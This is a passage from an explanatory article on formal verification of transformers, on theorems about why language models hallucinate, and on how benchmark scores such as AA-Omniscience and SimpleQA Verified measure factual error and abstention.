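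Another tool, ACT, got credit for all 200, but this is weak evidence of progress on transformers. The proposers had also removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues note this weakness, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

Only one set of questions in the main competition involved language. It uses networks with about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which is reduced to 30 numbers. The proposers generated rephrasings of a sentence and drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all their vectors. The task is to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled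 all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, many points in a box probably match no sentence, and a new rephrasing could fall outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model that made the vectors.

Verification programs have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude writing the code, and the judges found no wrong answers from it. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Even then, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact while computers round numbers, and rounding can push an output that is very close to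 a boundary across it.

### Undecidable in theory, very hard in practice

All these questions concern inputs of a fixed size, but a transformer can also read texts of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard verification is in that case. It studies encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return one number, as a spam filter might. The problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts at least one text, meaning that it outputs 1 for that text.

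Many verification problems include the simpler problem of deciding whether an encoder accepts any text at all. Suppose an encoder should accept a text only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. Proving that it meets this requirement means showing that it accepts no text with a misplaced key. A method that can do this for any property can also solve the simpler problem.

For a certain class of idealised encoders, it has been proved undecidable whether a given encoder accepts any text at all: no program can always answer this correctly, however long it runs. The proof uses a puzzle about laying tiles according to matching rules, which is already known to be undecidable. For each version of the puzzle, one can build an encoder that accepts a text exactly when the text spells out a correct solution. A program that answered the question for encoders could therefore also determine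 whether each version of the puzzle has a solution.

These encoders read texts of unlimited length and calculate with unlimited precision. Letting the precision grow only slowly with the length of the text, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's work on what a single pass can compute, doesn't help, and the question stays undecidable. Two other restrictions make it decidable:

- If the text has a maximum length, a program can in principle try every text. The problem is then NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in ordinary digits, since a few digits can express an enormous length.
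- If the encoder calculates with a fixed number of bits, as quantized models do, a program can find the answer even without a limit on length. With the repeating position codes that are common in practice, the problem is in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position codes, it is NEXPTIME-hard.

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time. A NEXPTIME-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, but they have not yet proved this for NP-complete problems.

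Any language model in use has a limited context and a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it directly. The results on bounded encoders matter more in practice. They rule out an efficient, fully automatic tool that proves every true property of every transformer and never proves a false one. They don't rule out a proof about one particular model, or a tool that sometimes fails to reach an answer. Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing methods for transformers are incomplete in this way. Researchers proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks even though the general problem is NP-complete, and a hardness result for a whole class of networks is poor evidence about how hard any one of them is to verify. Sälzer and colleagues leave out encoder-decoder transformers, which also generate text, because these are so powerful in the idealised setting that almost every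 such question about them is easily shown to be undecidable.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Testing a network on every possible input can prove a claim about its behavior if there are few enough inputs. For example, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. Proving a claim about a larger network requires a shorter argument, based on some knowledge of how the network works.

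In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. A strategy that uses no knowledge of how the model works has to check every possible list, while one that uses the fact that attention favours larger numbers can cover many lists at once. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model's mechanism, and that for a given kind of proof, a more faithful account of it gave a better bound.

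The part of a matrix that the account leaves unexplained looks like noise. Its effects mostly cancel in a normal run, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and these allowances add up. Gross and colleagues call them compounding structureless errors and regard them as a key challenge for the method. A large language model has many more layers in which they can build up.

### A verified circuit the size of GPT-2

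In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to verify circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The two tasks were to close a quotation with the kind of mark that opened it, single or double, and to close a square or curly bracket with one of the same kind.

To make the model simpler to reason about, he trained it with functions made of straight-line pieces in place of the softmax in attention and the curved function in the feed-forward blocks, then removed all 25 rescaling steps. Its prediction error was 3.21, slightly above the 3.13 of an ordinary version. He then searched for circuits by deleting connections and checking whether the rest still gave the right answer. The best small circuit for quotation marks had 17 connections and failed on one of 512 new prompts. For brackets, the only circuit he found that got all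 512 right kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks differ in little except the characters, so the model evidently spreads similar abilities over its parts in very different ways.

A circuit with one known error cannot be proved correct, so he built one. He replaced two attention heads with short written programs that select tokens by their identity and position. He froze all the other weights and adjusted only the ones that read out the programs' results. The final circuit needed just one of the two programs, with three connections: from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, from there to the program, and from the program to the output scores. Over 1,280 listed prompts, a program using exact fractions verified four properties in 67 seconds:

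- The circuit prefers the right quotation mark on every prompt.
- Changing the quoted content doesn't change the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary, because removing it gives the wrong answer on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the final hidden vector changes by up to 0.01.

Only the last of these covers infinitely many cases, and it needs just one line of algebra. Each token's score comes from its own row in the final matrix. If each number in the vector changes by at most ε, the gap between the scores of tokens y and t can shrink by at most

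> ε × (sum of the absolute differences between the rows of y and t)

If the rows were (2, 1) and (0, −1), the differences would add up to 4. Any change of less than 0.025 would then be too small to close a gap of 0.1. In Somani's circuit, the lowest such limit for any prompt was about 0.015.

He acknowledges that the proof covers a modified model, not the one that training produced, and that it compares only the two quotation marks, so another token could in principle outscore both. A solver also found an input outside the list on which the circuit is wrong. The original model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both of the chosen heads switched off, so it has another, unverified way of doing the task. Hochman and colleagues found similar alternative routes for facts. A proof about one route through a network may therefore reveal little about what the whole network does.

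Cryptography can be used to prove that an entire, much larger computation was carried out correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that can prove in under 25 seconds that a given output came from running GPT-2. Anyone can check the proof, which is about 101 kilobytes, without seeing the model's weights. This would be useful to a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model. But the proof doesn't show whether the output is true. If GPT-2 answers that Marie Curie was born in Paris, zkGPT can prove that the answer came from GPT-2 just as easily as if it were correct.

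### The missing specification of truth

Suppose that computing power were unlimited, and a tool could settle any question about any network. To verify a language model's facts, one would have to give it something like

> for every prompt x, every statement in N(x) is true

The model and the set of prompts can be defined exactly. Proving that the model's sentences are true would also require a reliable way to translate them into formal statements, which is a separate problem. Even if that were solved, "is true" would have to be replaced by a formula that the verification tool can evaluate, and nobody has one that works for sentences as plain as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Tarski's theorem is not the reason, since the problematic sentences it constructs could be left out.

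A proof doesn't make its axioms true, as with the premise that put Warsaw in France. Supposing that Curie was born in Paris leads to no logical contradiction. People know that she wasn't because someone was present at her birth in 1867, others recorded it, and historians compared the records. A specification can include her birth in Warsaw as an axiom, and the verification tool will then accept models that say "Warsaw". If an editor had entered "Paris" by mistake, the tool would accept models that say "Paris", and the proof would be equally valid.

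The most obvious list of axioms is a database such as Wikidata. A tool can then check whether a statement is in the database, instead of whether it is true. But fewer than half of the entities that GPT-4.1 named in the GPTKB crawl were in Wikidata, so whoever writes the specification has to decide how to treat missing statements. Under the closed-world assumption they count as false, and the model fails for saying many true things. If they count as acceptable, the model can pass while inventing people. A third option is to forbid the model from saying anything that isn't in the database, but then one could just query the database instead.

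Facts also change. A proof that a model names the right mayor of Warsaw remains valid after the city elects a new one, because neither the weights nor the axioms have changed, but the axioms are now out of date. Adding dates to the axioms helps with past facts, as it did with Curie's country of birth, but somebody still has to add each new fact and verify the model again.

Many ordinary statements have no exact truth conditions, and a formal definition makes them provable by replacing them with different claims. A tool could check "Warsaw is a large city" if "large" were defined as having more than a million inhabitants. But a city with 999,999 inhabitants would fail, and hardly anyone who uses the word means to draw a line there. "Curie was the most important physicist of her time" is even harder to formalize, because historians who agree on all the facts may still disagree about it.

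Arithmetic has none of these problems. Two rules define addition for all whole numbers:

> x + 0 = x
> x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Every correct sum follows from the rules of addition, without witnesses, updates or judgement about borderline cases. One could test a language model on all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, with fixed wording and the most probable token chosen at each step. This would either prove that the model always adds them correctly under those conditions or find a sum that it gets wrong.

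A single claim can depend on both kinds of fact. The rules of the Gregorian calendar are enough to prove that 7 November 1867 was a Thursday, but proving that Marie Curie was born on a Thursday also requires her date of birth.

None of this depends on how a model stores its facts. Even if someone could print them all as triples, people would still have to compare them with evidence.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

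Engineers do use formal methods on systems that act in the physical world, and some researchers want to extend this to advanced AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the most prominent plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
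- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The ACAS Xu proofs show why the first component is needed. They establish that a network gives particular advice for particular sensor readings. Proving that two aircraft will not collide would also require a model of how aircraft turn, how pilots or autopilots respond and how accurate the sensors are.

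Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees against major threats from AI are very unlikely in the near future. He points out that formal verification works on systems whose rules are completely specified, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules in that sense. Even if they did, a verifier would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is far beyond what we can collect for something like a human body or a city.

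The proposal already contains part of the answer, since it defines its guarantees relative to the world model and allows them to be quantitative. A world model can include the assumption that a sensor is accurate to within ten metres, or that a part fails at most once in a million hours, without predicting each reading. The verifier then proves an upper limit on the probability of harm. Engineers already reason this way about bridges and aircraft, and when a proof's assumptions are written down, people at least know what to check. This is a good answer for a machine with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings, but it is much less convincing for a system that can talk to anyone about anything, because the world model would have to include how people react to what they read. Dickson's objection is strongest for such systems, and nobody has yet produced a guarantee of this kind for a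 general-purpose language model.

The plan is meant to prevent harm and does not guarantee that a language model's statements are true. Adapting it to facts would require a world model that contains Curie's birthplace, along with everything else the language model might be asked about. The world model could use probabilities to record that a source is right 99 times out of 100, but someone would have to establish that figure by checking the source against other evidence. A more modest specification is possible for a small set of questions. It could require that a language model never contradict a copy of Wikidata saved on a particular day when asked about birthplaces in one of a fixed list of wordings. Anyone could verify this by running the model on every question in the set, and any errors left in its answers would come from Wikidata.

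## Must language models state falsehoods?

Researchers have proved several theorems showing that certain kinds of language models must make mistakes, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose model always states the truth. Journalists have cited such theorems as proof that hallucinations can never be stopped. The theorems' assumptions differ widely, and most of the theorems do not depend on how a model stores its facts.

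### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning one that can't be worked out from other facts about the person. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that models with a statistical property called calibration get arbitrary facts wrong at a predictable rate.

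The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The next birthday statement from the same source then has an estimated 20 per cent chance (200 in 1,000) of being new. This is because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 has a 20 per cent chance of giving a birthday that the other 999 do not contain. The next statement from the source is in almost the same position as the one removed.

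The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements were about 40 celebrities, with 20 statements each, then 200 of the 240 people, or 83 per cent, would appear only once.

The statistical property is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. The pieces of information that a calibrated model produces with a given probability must have the same probability, on average, in real text. About a fifth of the birthday statements in real text give birthdays the model has never seen, so about a fifth of a calibrated model's birthday statements must do the same. The model can only guess these dates, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so about 19.9 per cent of its birthday statements will be false.

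The full theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and at most one arbitrary fact per document, that false statements of the relevant kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

> error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. There are 364 false birthdays for every true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. This is larger than the 0.20 in the example, and the bound therefore proves nothing about birthdays. It works better for facts with a vast number of plausible alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about such lunches appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches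 it described.

The 2025 paper has a separate theorem for questions with a limited number of possible answers, which also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". For N training examples, and again with 99 per cent probability,

> error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, 20 per cent of them seen once, this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a calibrated model makes errors at least 18 per cent of the time. Nobody can raise the bound much further, because both papers also describe calibrated algorithms whose error rate is close to the share seen once.

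Marie Curie's birthplace appears on many web pages, so none of this implies that a model will get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about facts that follow from rules, such as sums. They point out that most books and articles are mentioned in several places, so when models invent references, the cause is probably something else, such as a lack of capacity.

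*Innovation* (2026) examines how much these results depend on their assumptions. One version of the 2023 bound assumes less about how probable the unseen facts are, but its error term grows with the size of the training text, so the bound becomes vacuous once the text is large enough. The paper also derives new bounds from the probability a model assigns to unseen statements. These bounds apply whether or not the model is calibrated.

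### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues derived their results by comparing text generation with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid statements, drawn with the frequencies they have in the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from a list of all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

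> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's own output is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements.
- δ is the gap between two totals for the accepted statements: the probability the model gives them and the probability they have in the training text.

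The inequality comes from adding up two kinds of mistake. If the model accepts some of the errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so its chance of producing an error is at least the share of errors that it accepts. If it rejects valid statements that make up, say, a tenth of real text, then about a tenth of its own output must also be rejected statements, to within δ. Only a little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 comes from the fact that each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

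If a person's birthday is absent from the training data, a model might assign each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

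Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small in a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce its prediction error, so training tends to remove the gap. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this argument. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and further training made it less so, although the theorems use a slightly different kind of calibration.

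The inequality also covers mistakes about things that a better model could learn, unlike a birthday that never appeared in the training text. A model that looks only at the last two words cannot tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably.

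A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality, because real text rarely consists of that answer, so δ is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their proofs do not depend on architecture, and a developer remains free to give up calibration. Storchan (2026), however, in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, tells French readers that their work shows hallucinations to be inherent in the statistical architecture of language models.

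### Why guessing pays in tests

Developers train their base models further, partly to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way most tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score (1/365) than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

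They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3:

```
chance of being right    right-or-wrong scoring    penalty of 3
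1/365                           0.003                 −2.99
0.60                            0.60                  −0.60
0.75                            0.75                   0.00
0.90                            0.90                   0.60
"I don't know"                  0.00                   0.00
```

Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 75 per cent. Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that American university entrance tests once used. The proposal is new in stating the threshold in each question and in changing how the main tests are scored, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

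The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that scoring is why current models guess. Whether it is depends on how much developers shape their models to do well on such tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports one suggestive comparison, in which OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model but guessed far more often and made more mistakes. Training the same model under both scoring rules would be a stronger test.

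Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in May 2026 and put the argument about scoring in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion with a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They define the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for every input, and count any departure from f as a hallucination. To keep the example small, suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions:

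```
            question 1    question 2    question 3
model 1        yes           no            yes
model 2        no            no            yes
model 3        yes           yes           no

truth          no            yes           yes
```

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's to question 2 and model 3's to question 3, so each model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models if a program can generate the list, and a program can then compute the correct answers too. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can also be chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 is wrong about every question from question 2 onwards, and every model is wrong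 infinitely often.

The proof uses only one property of language models, which is that they are computer programs. The rows could also be databases, calculators or proof checkers, so the result cannot reveal a weakness specific to language models. For each program, the proof finds a computable truth that the program gets wrong. But if the computable truth is fixed first, some program gets everything right, namely the one that computes it.

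Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real world, hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. This inference doesn't work for ordinary facts. In their proof, they define the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, which gives no reason to think that the real answers to questions about birthplaces follow that pattern. The paper is more convincing about particular problems, such as deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. Logicians have long known that no program can answer all such questions correctly. But a model can fail on one of them without stating a falsehood, either by declining to answer or by never finishing.

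The argument also doesn't show how often a model is wrong, because the table doesn't include how often people ask each question. All the errors could be on strings of characters that nobody will ever type.

### Abstention and rare errors

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also note that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that gets outside information, such as from a database. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates what remains of the result when a system may abstain. For some families of questions, no program can answer every one correctly, so a program that never errs must leave some unanswered. The paper claims no new theorem, but its version is more useful because it lets people decide how many unanswered questions they will accept.

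Avoiding errors can also limit what a model can write. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the extreme example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model", which is always true. Kalai and colleagues summarise the paper's result as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid sentences or miss part of the range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that may keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate. It proves that some collections of languages can be generated only if such errors are allowed, and that the permitted rate determines which collections these are. Both papers treat a language as a set of valid strings, so their results concern learning such sets in general and do not give an error rate for any existing chatbot.

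Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) answer the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, and prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every program gets wrong infinitely often (so no program can compute it). But infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. If people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others errs about once in a million questions.

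They then prove that, with enough correct training examples, the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is. The algorithm in the proof memorises pairs of questions and answers, and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. This works because, with enough data, nearly every question that people ask will have come up in training. The amount of data grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Their formula gives more than 10³⁴ examples for texts of up to 23 characters (the length of "Marie Curie was born in") made from 26 letters and the space. They also show that no algorithm can avoid needing such amounts of data without further assumptions about language.

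This is a good reply to the diagonal argument. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong birthday, the cause is its data or its training, not a theorem about all computer programs. But the reply does not answer Kalai and Vempala. Their theorem assumes perfect training data from the same source as the text on which the model is judged, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as a theorem about training data that differs from the real world. The two results are compatible because, with 10³⁴ examples, hardly any question would come up only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. Real training text is far smaller, and some obscure birthdays appear on the internet only once.

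### The part played by implicit storage

Most of these results would be the same for a model that stored its facts as triples. The Good–Turing estimate describes the source and the sample, so anyone who reads the same text or builds a database from it will lack the same birthdays. But a query for a missing triple returns nothing, whereas softmax gives some probability to every possible answer, including all 365 dates. A language model therefore has to learn when to say it doesn't know, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done with its features for unfamiliar names.

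Storage does matter when memory is short. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a language model to a Bloom filter, a compact record that programmers use to check whether an item is on a list without storing the list. A Bloom filter never rejects an item that is on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't. By a classical result, any filter of this kind with b bits of memory per listed item must wrongly accept at least about one in 2ᵇ of the other items, if those greatly outnumber the list. At this minimum rate, a filter with 7 bits per birthday would accept nearly three wrong dates for each person on average, while one with 12 bits would accept a wrong date for fewer than one person in ten.

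Guo and Li extend this to systems that give degrees of confidence. They prove that, for facts without a pattern, the best use of limited memory is to be highly confident of some falsehoods as well as the facts, even with perfect data and training. Forgetting some of the facts, or abstaining on them, would use the memory less efficiently. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to tying falsehoods to the way a language model stores facts. But the cause is compression, and a Bloom filter makes the same kind of error even though people designed every part of it. An implicit store with enough room for each fact would not have this problem.

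It is also unclear how far current models are from that point. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts they took from even the least visited Wikipedia pages, but often failed to recall them without written reasoning. Neither a shortage of memory nor a gap in the training text explains such a failure when the model has stored the fact.

Kalai and Vempala suggest letting a model consult a database of facts while it writes, even one built only from its own training text. This could correct errors that come from compression or poor recall. Such a database would have no entry for a birthday that the training text never mentions, so the model would still have to abstain or guess.

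## How often do language models get facts wrong?

None of these theorems gives an error rate for a model in use, so researchers measure these rates by asking models questions and marking the answers. The results vary widely, even within one family of models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1 per cent on LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own test, GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8 per cent. The models did not search the web in either test.

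Both figures can be right, because the tests' questions differ greatly in difficulty and the tests define errors differently. LongFact's usual marking program looks for any search results that support a claim. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination unless the source the model cited supports it.

### Percentages of what?

Error rates also depend on what one divides by. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30:

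```
wrong answers as a share of
    all questions                  10 of 100     10%
    all answers given              10 of 70      14%
    all questions not got right    10 of 40      25%
```

Someone who believes the model's answers will be misled 14 per cent of the time. The 25 per cent is how often the model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calls this the hallucination rate. It can be high even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. For example, a model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

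For long answers, researchers must also choose whether to count false claims or answers that contain at least one. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, then 64 per cent of answers with 20 claims will contain an error.

### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state without documents or a search, using 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

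The prompt told the models to answer only if they were confident. Their main measure, the net score, runs from −100 to 100:

> net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

A model that declined every question would score zero. Only three of the 36 models scored higher in November 2025, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The first two columns below come from the paper and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that announced the test. The other two are calculated from these, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

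```
                    right    hallucination    wrong, of all    wrong, of right
                             rate             questions        and wrong answers
GPT-5 (high)         39%         81%              49%               56%
Grok 4               39%         64%              39%               50%
Claude 4.1 Opus      36%         48%              31%               46%
Claude 4.5 Haiku     16%         26%              22%               58%
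```

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. Its rate was low because it declined most of the many questions it couldn't answer. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5 was, which someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could easily miss.

Scores are much higher a year later. In October 2026, the company released a new version of the test without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on 1 November 2026, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. These two numbers are enough to work out how often it was wrong. If a is the share of all questions it got right and w the share it got wrong, then

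> a − w = 0.54, and w = 0.11 × (1 − a)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11a = 0.65, so a is about 0.59 and w about 0.05. The model therefore answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and declined or only partly answered 37 per cent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Excluding the questions it declined or only partly answered, about 7 per cent of its answers were wrong.

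Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but a net score of 46. Because the net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, Claude must have got 22 per cent of the questions wrong, nearly five times as many as Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude's hallucination rate was about 69 per cent. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a three-point penalty, which matches a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude 2.

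Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was probably low partly because it declined many questions.

The rise from 4.8 to 54 is strong evidence of progress. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but removing easy questions should have lowered the best score. Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the rise. The company publishes some of its questions and keeps the others private, and across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Developers may still have trained their models for this style of test, in which the prompt encourages them to decline to answer, an instruction that chatbot users rarely give.

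### The same model with a different prompt

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, has become a standard test of factual recall. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced it to 1,000 better-checked questions, such as the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Their results also show how a ranking can hide differences in how often models decline:

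```
                  right    wrong    declined    right, of answers given
Gemini 2.5 Pro     55%      44%        1%               56%
GPT-5              51%      44%        5%               54%
Claude Opus 4      19%      16%       65%               54%
```

Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer correct answers than GPT-5, but when it did answer, it was right just as often, and it made well under half as many false statements. The ranking used a compromise between the first and last columns, which put Claude seventh out of 13 models.

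Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools answer nearly all the questions correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring recall from memory.

The research institute Epoch AI runs the same test, and in August 2026 it began telling models that there was no penalty for being wrong and that it preferred an uncertain guess to "I don't know". Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that models had differed widely in how often they declined to answer. With no instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. After the change, models declined under 1 per cent on average, down from 15 per cent. The new scores allow a fairer comparison of how much models can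 recall, but they can't be used to estimate how often models volunteer false answers. Epoch AI withdrew its earlier scores because of this change, so the new ones shouldn't be read as a continuation of them.

None of these tests measures how often models get ordinary facts wrong. SimpleQA uses questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4, and Haas and colleagues then favoured questions that three later models had failed. This selection would have excluded easy questions, such as where Marie Curie was born.

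### Answers with a search engine or a document

A model that can look things up should make fewer mistakes. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models in four settings: from memory, with a search engine, from a supplied document and from an image. Here are the results for three of them, with the percentage of correct answers in each setting:

```
                   memory    search    document    image
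Gemini 2.5 Pro      63.2      63.9       74.2       46.9
Gemini 3 Pro        76.4      83.8       69.0       46.1
Claude 4.5 Opus     30.6      73.2       62.1       39.2
```

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 68.8 per cent. In the image test, an answer fails if it leaves out essential facts, and in the memory and search tests a model loses credit for declining to answer, so the score doesn't mean that over 30 per cent of Gemini's statements were false.

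For the search test, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine and 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Gemini 3 Pro got about 12 per cent wrong and declined to answer 4 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus got about 10 per cent wrong but ranked lower because it declined to answer 17 per cent. When answering the memory questions, Claude had been wrong about 55 per cent of the time.

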